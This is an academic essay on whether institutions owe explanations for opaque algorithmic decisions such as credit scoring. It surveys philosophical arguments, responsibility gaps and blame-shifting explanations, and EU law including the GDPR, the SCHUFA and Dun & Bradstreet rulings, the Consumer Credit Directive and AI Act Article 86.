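On Vredenburgh's account, institutions owe explanations to the individuals they affect. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that they owe them mainly to the political community. He is concerned with power, the ability to shape other people's lives without their being able to do the same in return. The head of the company behind COMPAS could affect bail decisions across dozens of jurisdictions by telling its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Lazar argues:

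1. Good results alone do not normally make it permissible to exercise power over others. Those who exercise it must also follow proper procedures and have the authority to do so.
2. They meet these conditions only if reasonably competent citizens can determine that they do.
3. Citizens can determine this only if those in power can explain how they make decisions, including how they use computers to make them.

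To support the step about what citizens can determine, Lazar describes a town that secretly deputises 1,000 randomly chosen residents to fine people for littering and keeps no record of their names. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up litter, the passer-by cannot tell a constable from an impostor. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority.

The example supports less than Lazar needs, because a badge would solve the constables' problem without explaining how the town selected them. Lazar has a separate argument for making reasons public. He imagines someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and, by luck, does well. This person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. A community that leaves its decisions to a model nobody understands is in a similar position. This argument is more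 persuasive, though it shows only that opacity makes a community less self-governing, a loss the community might accept for a large enough gain.

Lazar thinks those in power should give more than the justifications Babic and colleagues propose for hospitals, because a justification doesn't show how they reached a decision or what right they had to make it. A wise and kind dictator might justify everything he did, and his subjects would still have reason to overthrow him. Citizens may also need explanations most when a decision was unjustified.

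Lazar makes an exception for medicine, where most people would choose a more effective treatment over one that doctors can explain. Trials can measure how well a treatment works, and doctors usually want what their patients want. He thinks these conditions are often missing when agencies and companies use computers to predict behaviour. Secrecy may also be legitimate if people would otherwise game the system. In that case, the explanation can go to citizens' representatives, just as an army may account for its methods privately to the civilians who oversee it.

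Lazar argues that citizens need to know which rules a model is supposed to apply, what data developers trained it on, who made the important choices and who authorised them. An organisation can answer these questions from its records even if the model is opaque. Other questions, such as whether the model treats like cases alike or gives a different result after a trivial change to the input, require testing. The hardest demand to meet is that a system decide for the right reasons, and here Lazar asks for models whose features have identifiable effects "where possible". His argument thus requires a true account of the whole decision system, but it does not require the model itself to be intelligible.

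It also gives a refused borrower a weaker claim to an explanation than it gives someone judged by a court or welfare agency. Lazar distinguishes governments, which act in citizens' name, from companies that govern on their behalf, such as platforms enforcing copyright law. An ordinary business has only the community's permission to operate. It must be able to show that it has this permission, but the stricter procedural standards may not apply.

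Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, draws on Lazar but uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, to mean that people believe those in power exercise it rightfully. Where nobody can explain each output, Abiri suggests publishing stable principles for the whole system, sending short letters of reasons after serious decisions, and giving people a way to have decisions reconsidered. These measures are practical, but belief is a risky standard, because a persuasive letter could strengthen it even if the reasons given were false. Reconsideration is therefore the most important of the measures, since it can expose false reasons. Lazar avoids the problem by requiring people's understanding to be justified.

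### Agency, consideration and virtue

One argument bases the duty to explain on agency rather than political authority. People can form plans and act on their own reasons only if they know and understand what is happening to them. Anyone whose decision seriously affects this ability therefore owes them an explanation they can use. Automated decisions may threaten this ability more often, but the duty is the same whether a person or a machine makes the decision. If an overworked doctor tells a patient by phone that a heart condition requires surgery but gives no reasons, the patient has as much cause to complain as if a computer had sent the news.

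Günther and Kasirzadeh favour stricter standards for algorithms in some situations, so they would reject the idea that algorithms and humans always deserve equal treatment. The argument's conclusion also has a problem, because someone can need understanding without needing to understand the model. The heart patient deciding about surgery needs to know the evidence for the diagnosis, the likely results and the alternatives. A doctor can provide this justification from scans and clinical trials. But a refused borrower who wants to plan a new application needs to know what would change the lender's answer, and a false statement about that could waste years of saving.

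In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) focus on what decision-makers do before a decision rather than what people receive after it. They argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they judge, and that these duties cover both the decision-makers' beliefs and their actions. Using an automated system sometimes violates these duties, and when it does, the violation counts strongly against opaque systems.

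Suppose a housing officer evicts a tenant because of a high risk score, and cannot tell whether the score reflects unpaid rent or a typing error. The officer has arguably not considered the tenant's case, even if eviction was the right decision. A letter explaining the decision, written the next day, would not fix this, because the officer has to consider the case before deciding it.

A defender of reliability could reply that the officer did consider the tenant, by choosing the most accurate method available. Doctors rely on laboratory tests whose chemistry they cannot explain, and nobody accuses them of neglecting their patients. But doctors normally weigh a test result against what else they know about the patient, so the reply is much weaker when a score alone determines the decision. Grant and colleagues claim only that automated systems sometimes violate the duties, so their argument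 is compatible with doctors' reliance on tests.

For Khalili (2023), in *Against the opacity, and for a qualitative understanding, of artificially intelligent technologies*, the harm falls on the character of the people who use these systems. His argument has two premises:

1. Opaque AI suits users who do not care about understanding decisions that influence their lives.
2. People who do not care about this fail to realise their moral capacity.

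He concludes that opaque AI suits people who fail to realise their moral capacity and is inappropriate for those who want to realise it. He supports the first claim by arguing that any technology works smoothly only if people behave in ways that let it. An opaque system runs more efficiently when users never ask for reasons than when they insist on them. He thinks the efficiency of such systems eventually produces people who willingly hand over their reasoning. The premise about moral capacity draws on the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who holds that people need to notice and understand what matters morally before they can be just, honest or caring.

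The conclusion does not quite follow. A lift suits people who dislike exercise, but people who run every morning use it too. A conscientious judge could use an opaque score, distrust it and look for other evidence. Khalili needs the stronger claim that using opaque systems makes people less attentive to reasons. That may be true, but people can be inattentive even when they are given reasons, as the radiologists who used GPT-4 apparently were.

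Khalili thinks users need what he calls qualitative understanding, a grasp of what using the system will mean for their lives, but need not understand the computation. He mentions a plan by Iran's science ministry to use AI in recruiting academics. Applicants would need to know the criteria and judge whether they were fair, which they could do without following the mathematics. A post-hoc explanation could therefore be enough if it stated the real criteria. He also denies that explanations are valuable in themselves, since one that helped terrorists plan an attack would not be good.

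### The case against a right

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, there is no such right. They examine three versions: a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on the idea that public power needs reasons all citizens can accept, and a right to a higher-level explanation of an entire automated system. They find each superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than some alternative at securing what people really want. Sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right.

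Some critics of a right to explanation also object that its supporters demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies based on social or natural science. For example, a government may set a speed limit using a statistical model of accidents, and nobody thinks it owes every driver an explanation of the model.

This last objection fails against some of the arguments it targets. Vredenburgh's right applies to any institution with enough power over people, including one without computers, such as Kafka's court. The argument from agency also applies equally to human and automated decisions. A speed limit is in any case a public rule that drivers can read and obey, so they can still largely advocate for themselves.

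The point about rarity is harder to answer. A right can be worth having even if people seldom need it, such as the right to appeal in a system where most rulings are sound. Someone who has received no explanation also cannot tell whether theirs is one of the rare cases. But Vredenburgh's test requires explanations to protect people better than the alternatives do. If regular audits caught nearly all wrongful refusals, they might protect people better. Philosophical argument cannot settle the empirical question of how many wrongful refusals audits miss and how many of those an explanation would reveal.

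The kind of explanation also matters. In John-Mathews's loan experiment, a points table helped people improve their applications far more than Shapley values did. A right to see the rules therefore seems more worthwhile than a right to whatever explanation the lender chooses.

Taylor (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*. She argues that the moral reasons for wanting explanations require something that is difficult, perhaps impossible, to get from automated systems, and she recommends judging these systems by their outcomes. This is a serious challenge for anyone who expects an opaque model to have reasons as a person does. But a borrower can ask the lender, which chose the model and can say why it thinks late payments should count. If the model is opaque, that answer may not describe how the lender reached its decision. Good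 overall outcomes also do not rule out a mistake in that borrower's file.

### What each argument requires

The table sets out what would satisfy each argument if it succeeded.

| Argument | Who needs the explanation | What would satisfy the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Prima facie duty of explicability | The person using the system and the person affected | A faithful explanation, unless a weightier duty overrides it |
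| Informed self-advocacy | The person affected | A faithful explanation of the rules, with the reasons for them; an intelligible system for serious harms and entitlements if no such explanation is available |
| Legitimate power | Citizens or their representatives | A faithful explanation of the whole decision system, including the people behind it |
| Agency | The person affected | A justification for choosing between options; a faithful explanation for planning a response |
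| Due consideration | The decision-maker, before deciding | An intelligible system, or a faithful explanation that arrives in time |
| Virtue | The person using the system | A faithful account of its criteria and consequences |
| Against a right | Usually nobody | Other safeguards, such as testing outcomes |

A justification alone can satisfy only the argument from agency, and only for some decisions. Most of the other arguments allow an opaque system in principle, if its explanations are faithful. An organisation that uses an opaque system on this basis has to establish that its explanations are faithful, which is difficult when nobody can follow the system and different measures of faithfulness disagree. A lender that uses a points table meets the condition by showing people the table.

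## Who answers for an opaque decision

A lender can show people its points table without being accountable for its decisions, because it may still be able to ignore applicants who find a mistake in the table and complain. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

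Under this definition, transparency is not enough for accountability, because publishing information does not oblige anyone to examine it. Bovens also requires that consequences be possible, though they need not come from the forum. In many countries an ombudsman cannot punish an agency but can expose its failings to a parliament that will put pressure on it. A refusal letter is only the first part of this relationship. The applicant can question the lender, but usually only a regulator, an ombudsman or a court can make the lender change its decision.

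Responsibility for a decision can mean answerability, blame or liability. Answerability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to give reasons for a decision and bear the consequences. Blame is a judgement that someone acted badly. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, which the law sometimes imposes on people who did nothing wrong. These can fall on different parties. If a bank refuses a loan because a clerk carelessly mistyped the applicant's income, the clerk may deserve the blame, the head of lending has to explain the refusal, and the bank pays compensation. If nobody understands the bank's model, a court can still order the bank to pay, but nobody can truthfully give the reasons for the model's decisions.

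### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines cause some harms for which nobody is justly responsible. He began with ordinary devices. If someone burns down their house with a candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Operating instructions tell owners how a device will behave, and by using it they accept responsibility for that behaviour. No manual can do this for a machine that works out its own behaviour from experience. The argument runs as follows:

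1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. They are therefore not responsible for what it does in that case, and neither is anyone else.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. When an accident is nobody's fault, society usually shares the cost through taxes or insurance. Matthias feared that learning machines would make such cases common enough to threaten ordinary morality and the legal idea of liability.

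The lift is a strong example because it keeps learning while people use it. A credit model may stop learning before the lender makes any decisions with it. The lender can then test it on thousands of cases in advance and rerun any decision later. Matthias accepts that people can test a trained neural network, but objects that they cannot inspect what it has stored. He says they can inspect and correct systems that store their knowledge as explicit rules, so the lender with the points table cannot use his argument as an excuse, even if training produced the points.

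It also does not clearly excuse the other lender, which chose to use an opaque model. That lender knew the model would wrongly refuse some applicants, even though it could not foresee which ones. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, warns that blaming a failure on a system's "autonomous nature" distracts from the human decisions behind its training and deployment. Matthias argues that knowing how often a machine fails does not settle who is responsible for a particular failure, because that knowledge is no guarantee against it. But people are often responsible for risks without knowing who will be harmed. For example, a haulage firm that skips brake checks is responsible for the resulting crash even though it could not have known which lorry would be involved.

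Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an adaptive lift without proper warnings, but adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. He thinks society cannot do without learning machines for tasks such as planetary exploration, traffic control and diagnosis in places without specialists. A lender can much less plausibly claim that it had no alternative, because it could usually have chosen a readable model.

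The lender's choice is a good reason to make it pay for mistakes, and to blame it if it chose carelessly, but it isn't a reason for any particular refusal. If the lender tells an applicant that it expected five refusals in a hundred to be wrong, it has explained its policy without explaining why it refused that applicant. The same problem arises when a senior person accepts responsibility for a system in advance, as some makers of self-driving cars have promised to do for accidents. Someone will pay, but may know nothing about what went wrong. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an argument that a model could at best supply a causal history of what it did, so a human has to provide the justification. If the model is opaque, that human may not have even the causal history to work from.

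It can also be hard to decide which human should answer. The Blog of the American Philosophical Association (2023) finds no clear case for blaming the institutions that deploy a system, blaming its developers, or dividing the blame between them. The developer of a credit model can point out that the lender set the threshold, and the lender can reply that it could not see inside the model. However, a forum can ask the developer about the training data and the lender about the threshold without first settling how much blame each deserves.

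In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman reports that some philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps exist, some accept them without much concern, and others think they are a serious problem. For loan decisions, the doubters seem right about liability and about blame for careless deployment. Matthias's argument is stronger for answerability, because the lender may be unable to give its reasons for refusing a particular applicant.

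### Explanations that move the blame

A post-hoc explanation can make it look as though somebody has answered for a lender's decision when nobody has, which would be obvious if the lender gave no explanation. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that such explanations can shift blame away from a system's designers, by which they mainly mean the companies that develop it.

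Some of the blame may go to the algorithm, since people blame AI systems that make bail decisions about as much as they blame human judges. Lima and colleagues draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that people blame others for the reasons behind their actions. A system that appears to give its reasons may therefore seem a more suitable target. But an algorithm cannot suffer punishment, so blaming it gives nobody a motive to do better.

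Blame may also shift to decision-subjects, the people the system decides about. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations partly to give these people more control. Lima and colleagues reply that this control is often an illusion. The woman who was told that she needed $14,000 in her account may seem to be at fault for not having it, although nobody had told her about the requirement and she might have had no way to meet it. Loan officers can also be blamed, because they are closest to the decision. Designers can encourage any of these shifts because they decide what an explanation contains.

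Lima and colleagues rely on reasoning and earlier studies rather than a new experiment. The studies they cite found that people blame algorithms with or without explanations, so the claim that explanations increase this blame is still a hypothesis.

The shift towards decision-subjects has a firmer basis in how the methods work. SHAP and counterfactual searches deal only with a model's inputs, which in a credit model describe the applicant. The lender's threshold, its training data and its decision to use this model are not inputs, so they receive no share of the score. The opaque lender would have approved the applicant's score of 0.81 if its threshold had been 0.80, but the usual tools would never produce that explanation. The other lender's letter also describes what the applicant lacked rather than what the lender chose, but its table at least shows the pass mark.

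Lima and colleagues recommend readable models over post-hoc explanations because designers then have to consider how the model works as they build it. They also want organisations to record the human decisions made at every stage, starting with the decision to commission a system. They do not hold designers responsible for everything, since a user may use a system in a harmful way that nobody could have foreseen.

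### Choosing the mildest explanation

The party that explains a decision often has a reason to reveal as little as possible. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, contrast engineers repairing a model with a bank explaining a refusal. The engineers want the most revealing explanation they can find, while the bank knows the applicant may use the explanation against it. People who deal with each other for years have a reason to be truthful, because they would otherwise lose each other's trust. That reason is weaker when a bank refuses an applicant it never hears from again.

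The bank also has many explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues applied a common type of opaque model to a German credit dataset with 20 items about each person, and found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every individual. Suppose that ten of an applicant's 100 counterfactuals involve postcode, which might suggest discrimination. A lender that picked one at random would mention postcode in about one letter in ten. A lender that always picked the one least likely to lead to a complaint would never mention it. Every letter would be true, so checking whether the explanations were faithful would not reveal how the lender had chosen them.

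A provider can also change the explanations by changing the model. In one test, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP values could still differ considerably for a person on whom they agreed. On the credit data, for a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked with boosted trees also worked with logistic regression. The choice of comparison data also affects the explanation. In a constructed example, Bordt and colleagues compared a person first with that person's own group and then with everyone, and almost all of the attribution moved from one input to another.

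They conclude that an auditor who can query a model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the model directly. With the source code and training data, the auditor could also detect crude manipulation, but could not prove that one reasonable method of explanation was right and another wrong. The advice to test directly is good, as the test with paired loan applications showed, but it helps applicants only if someone with access to the model does it for them.

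Bordt and colleagues also claim that a complicated model has no "true internal reason" for a decision. That is right if it means that no single ranking of the inputs is correct. But whether the model would have approved the same applicant with a different postcode has a definite answer. An ombudsman who asks the lender that question leaves it much less choice in how to answer than one who asks for its reasons, because the lender can then choose the mildest ones.

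### Secrecy as a principal-agent problem

Outsiders can ask specific questions only if they know enough to suspect a problem, and organisations have reasons to keep them from knowing. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, compare this to other relationships in which one party, the principal, depends on another, the agent, who knows more and has its own interests, as when a homeowner cannot tell whether a builder has done good work. The paper treats the public as the principal and the organisations that build or use decision systems as the agents.

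This is easy to accept for a welfare office, which acts on the public's behalf. Cofone and Strandburg extend it to banks and employers because the law gives them duties to the public, such as not discriminating. The argument mainly requires that a bank have such duties and that outsiders cannot easily see whether it fulfils them. It depends less on calling the bank the public's agent, which many people would hesitate to do.

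An organisation's interests first diverge from those of the people it makes decisions about when it designs its system. A lender bears the loss when a borrower defaults. When it wrongly refuses someone, it loses only its profit on the loan, and the applicant bears the rest of the harm. It therefore has a stronger motive to avoid bad loans than wrongful refusals. Public bodies can have similar motives, since a released defendant who commits another crime may cause a scandal, while an unnecessary detention usually attracts little notice.

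Their interests diverge again over disclosure, which would reveal such choices. Organisations often justify secrecy by citing trade secrets or the danger that people will game the system. Cofone and Strandburg think these concerns are sometimes genuine but often exaggerated. Applicants can game a credit-scoring system only if it relies on rough indicators of creditworthiness that they can easily change without becoming better borrowers. They cannot change their age, and an applicant who pays off old debts to earn a higher score probably becomes a better borrower.

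To find out whether an organisation is neglecting the public's interest, Cofone and Strandburg would start with its error profile, which counts each kind of mistake separately for each social group. The figures below are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 800 |
| Of these, wrongly refused | 40 | 80 |
| Applicants who would not repay | 200 | 200 |
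| Of these, wrongly approved | 60 | 20 |
| Total mistakes | 100 | 100 |

The lender is wrong about 10% of each group, but it refuses twice as many good borrowers in group B. Cofone and Strandburg report a similar pattern for COMPAS, which made about as many mistakes with Black defendants as with white ones but was more likely to wrongly predict that Black defendants would reoffend.

They argue that strong disparities of this kind should create a rebuttable presumption in favour of further disclosure, meaning that the lender would have to disclose more unless it could give a good reason for the pattern. One such reason might be that little data exists about group B and collecting more would be very expensive. Disclosure could proceed in stages, with an auditor seeing the more sensitive details first. Publishing the error profile itself would not help applicants game the system or competitors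 copy it.

A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot count its wrongful refusals, the errors that matter most to applicants. Cofone and Strandburg suggest estimating errors by reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly, and say that an organisation with no error profile for an important system has already failed a minimum standard. They would also look at each group's approval rate, which is easy to collect but does not distinguish wrongful refusals from justified ones.

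An error profile can also fail to reveal a badly chosen target. The US health algorithm that used cost as a measure of illness might have shown no disparity if its owners had counted only errors in predicting cost. Cofone and Strandburg want errors measured against the ideal decision, but an organisation that has chosen the wrong target may well measure its errors against that target too.

They do not accept technical opacity as an excuse for silence. The organisation chose an opaque type of model. Even if nobody can follow how the model works, its builders can disclose what they trained it to predict, where the data came from, which groups the data underrepresent, how they tested it and what uses they intended. These are facts about people's decisions, and someone can answer for each of them. Disclosure still needs a forum that will act on it, and auditors and agencies can have interests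 of their own. An auditor paid by the lender, for instance, may not look very hard.

### One wrongful refusal at two lenders

The applicant in the opening example had held a job for 14 months and fell four points short on the points table. Suppose the applicant had actually been there for 41 months and a clerk had swapped the digits. Even two years would have earned six more points, enough to pass.

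At the lender with the points table, anyone who knows the applicant's work history can find the mistake by reading one row. The applicant can ask a loan officer to correct the row and add up the points again. The officer can then truthfully say, "We recorded your time in the job wrongly, and without that mistake we would have approved the loan." If the lender keeps the table secret, the applicant's only clue is the phrase "length of employment" in the letter, and the applicant has to rely on the staff to check.

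At the other lender, the wrong number is one of several hundred items. The applicant can still find it if the lender shows them the data it holds, because the model's opacity does not hide its inputs. The search takes longer, although the letter happens to mention length of employment. A loan officer can correct the number and run the model again. If the new score is 0.87, the officer can truthfully say that the lender would have approved the loan without the mistake. Nobody has to understand the model to do this, but the lender must have kept the version it used and the applicant's data.

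The opaque lender can therefore answer for a wrong input almost as well as the other lender, but it is in a much worse position if the fault lies in the rule. Suppose nobody mistyped anything, and the applicant has been in the job for 41 months but returned from parental leave 14 months ago. Both systems penalise the leave.

| | Points table | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the fault | Someone wrote a rule that restarts the count after leave | The model learned to lower scores after a gap in salary payments |
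| Who can find it | Anyone who reads the table and its rules | Someone with access to the model who thinks of testing for it |
| Whom the applicant can ask | The lender, which approved the rule | The lender, which chose the model, and the company that trained it |
| A truthful answer | "We restarted your count, which cost you at least six points" | "We do not know whether your leave counted against you, but we can test it" |

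The lender with the opaque model could test this by filling in the missing salary payments and running the model again. A higher score would show that the gap had counted against the applicant. But someone would first have to suspect that the gap mattered, and the letter gives no reason to, since it mentions only length of employment and income. A reader of the points table would come across the rule about leave without looking for it.

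Once the fault is known, the manager who approved the points table can try to defend the rule about leave, or admit that it was a mistake and remove it. Managers at the lender that used the model can explain why they chose it and what they tested, and a regulator can penalise them if they were careless. But they cannot tell the applicant why a gap in salary payments should count against a borrower, because nobody decided that it should.

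## Legal duties to explain a decision

A refused applicant can usually make a lender give its reasons only if a law requires the lender to do so. In the European Union, this duty comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 to almost every organisation that handles personal data. In the United States, it comes from a 1970s credit law. Neither law forbids post-hoc explanations, so it matters how accurate each law requires an explanation to be.

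### The GDPR and the dispute over its wording

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for instance where a contract requires such a decision, but the organisation must then at least let the person express a view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

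Neither article uses the word "explanation", which appears only in recital 71, where the text mentions a right to obtain an explanation of the decision. Recitals, which form the preamble to an EU law, help courts interpret it but do not create rights by themselves. Scholars therefore disagreed about whether people had a full right to explanation or only a limited right to be informed (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*). In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that people had only the limited right, which an organisation could satisfy with a general account of its system. Selbst and the legal scholar Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people to use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

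The dispute hardly matters for the lender with the points table, because an applicant given a general account of it could work out the reasons for their own result. With an opaque model, a general account may be useless to an applicant. Górski notes that income might have half the weight across all cases while credit history decides a particular one. He reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and Austria's Federal Administrative Court nevertheless required only general weights. An Advocate General, who advises the EU's highest court, had recommended giving both the general weights and the reasons for the individual result.

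### Two rulings of the EU Court of Justice

The Court of Justice first had to decide who owed the information. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv). Banks and other companies buy its scores. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only once it hurts"), describes how banks used to refer refused customers to SCHUFA, which replied that it had only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision.

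In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in case C-634/21 (SCHUFA) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The duty to explain can therefore fall on the credit bureau, which knows how it calculated the score, and not just on a bank that knows only the result.

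In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court's press release on the case (C-203/22), *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet failed to provide meaningful information about the logic involved. The court responsible for enforcing that finding did not know what Dun & Bradstreet had to do, so it asked the Court of Justice.

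The Court answered that the firm must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of their personal data it used and how. The explanation must also let the customer check that the data are correct, and it may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over only the algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. According to a digest by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, a full description of every step is not enough either (Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). The fictional bank that hid nothing from Lucie and showed her 150,000 weighted connections would therefore not have met this duty.

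This largely settles the dispute in favour of a right to explanation, at least for decisions under Article 22. The words "actually applied" also set a standard of faithfulness. A lender might explain a decision by fitting a simple model to imitate its own around that one case and reporting the simple model's weights. If the imitation is wrong about the case, even a clear letter does not describe what the lender actually applied.

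A counterfactual explanation does better, since the Court suggests something like one. But the woman who learned that she needed $14,000 in her account did not learn which other data the bank had used, or how. A true counterfactual could probably be part of a lawful explanation, but not all of it. A strict reading of the ruling would require the lender with the opaque model to either find a faithful explanation or switch to a model it can describe. A looser reading would allow a well-tested approximation. National courts will have to choose between these readings.

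The Court also ruled that a firm that wants to withhold information because it contains a trade secret or other people's protected data must give it to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. National law may not impose a general bar on access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This procedure is a sensible remedy for secrecy, but it doesn't make the information easier to understand, and a judge who receives a neural network's weights will understand them no better than Lucie did.

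The ruling also does not entitle applicants to the most useful explanation. Górski reports that courts in several countries had earlier decided that people need not receive enough information to recalculate their own score. A full points table would give them that information. A lender could therefore keep its table secret and still comply if it explained clearly enough how it had used the applicant's data.

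### SCHUFA in the German courts

The German Federal Court of Justice (BGH) applied these rulings on 21 October 2026 in four cases against SCHUFA. The claimants had each received a letter in 2023. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), the letters listed the stored data and the scores SCHUFA had sent to companies over the previous year, and gave a risk rating for each type of data, such as past payment defaults, recent credit activity or the length of the credit history. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at the scores. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell them more, and SCHUFA appealed.

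SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the cases go back to Dresden. The BGH held that a bureau owes a detailed explanation only of a score that was decisive for a decision with significant effects, such as a company's refusal of a contract. Claimants have to prove this, but the court made it fairly easy. Nicolas (2026) explains in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that courts will presume a score was decisive if SCHUFA sent it to a company and an unfavourable decision followed soon afterwards. Rijo reports that the judges named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

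The BGH's written reasons are less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. Where a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against one another. It cannot refuse merely by calling its method a business secret, and the 2023 letters contained too little information. For example, someone told only that their recent credit activity was rated as risky cannot tell whether that rating nearly decided the score or barely affected it. The BGH left the Dresden court to decide how detailed the explanation must be. It also told the claimants to reword two requests it found too vague, and doubted whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.

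Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, had already taken a similar view of when the right arises. Its ruling of 11 June 2026 concerned a man whose score a mail-order company had requested in 2019. A lower court had found that a bad score could lead the company to refuse payment by invoice or instalments automatically, but had not established that the company had refused him anything. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that the mere possibility of a contribution to an automated decision was not enough, and it annulled the lower court's judgment. This left unresolved whether the credit agency owed the man an explanation, more than five years after he first asked for his data in April 2021.

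Hubrig welcomes the German presumption but calls the rest of the decision a serious mistake, because people can examine the system only after it has harmed them. She thinks the BGH has reduced a right to control one's own data to a tool for limiting damage. Her objection is strong if, as Vredenburgh argues, people also need explanations to plan ahead, since planning requires knowing the rules in advance.

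Article 15(1)(h) gives the courts some support, since it ties the information to automated decisions under Article 22. But it requires the information "at least in those cases", which leaves room for a broader reading.

SCHUFA has since replaced the scores at issue. A presentation by Blasek (2025) gives more than 250 criteria for six industry-specific scores, while the new score, introduced in 2026, has twelve published criteria. This suggests that pressure to explain can lead an organisation to build a simpler model, which may help people more than any letter explaining the old one. The court rulings cannot be the only cause, since SCHUFA dates its transparency campaign to 2022, before the first EU ruling. The vzbv report from June 2026 collects complaints about how transparent and understandable the new score is.

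### Consumer credit and the AI Act

Two newer EU laws add rights to an explanation. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, covers assessments of whether a consumer can repay a loan. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk in fields such as employment, education and credit.

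| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | An automated decision with significant effects, including a score that proved decisive | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on a high-risk system's output, with significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
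| Who must explain | Whoever controls the processing, which can be a credit bureau | The lender | The deployer |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

The directive is easier for borrowers to use than the GDPR. Its protections apply whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, so a borrower does not have to show that a score was decisive or that a human merely approved it. The wording does not require a refusal either. Borrowers can also express their view and ask the lender to review the decision. But the directive covers only consumer credit, so someone who cannot get a flat because of a score still has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

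Górski finds the directive as unclear as the GDPR about what an explanation must contain. "Logic" could mean anything from the general purpose of a model to the formula that produced one score. Since the directive uses much the same language as the GDPR, courts may well apply the standard from the Dun & Bradstreet case to it. A post-hoc explanation would then be acceptable only if it described the real assessment. A lender that buys a score from a bureau would also need enough information from the bureau to give such an explanation.

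Germany added a provision on scoring, section 37a, to its data protection act, which Hubrig says was to take effect on the same day as the directive's rules. The industry association Bitkom (2026) supported the aim of legal certainty but objected in February to the draft's complete ban on using address data. Such a ban would address the earlier example of a lender that relied on postcode but cited income in its letters to applicants, because a lender that doesn't use addresses has no such influence to conceal. Other inputs may still carry some of the same information.

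Article 86 of the AI Act requires "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A lender with an opaque model could describe the system's role from its own records: the model returns a score, the lender refuses everyone below 0.85, and no member of staff can change the result. The "main elements of the decision" are harder to interpret. If they include what affected the score, the lender needs a faithful account of the model. If they mean only the lender's grounds for defending its decision, a justification might be enough. The article does not repeat the Court's words "actually applied", so it protects less against a plausible but false account.

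Article 86 may matter little for credit, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the directive already covers it. Article 86 will probably be used mainly in fields such as hiring and education, where no comparable rule exists and the GDPR does not cover decisions in which a human plays a real part.

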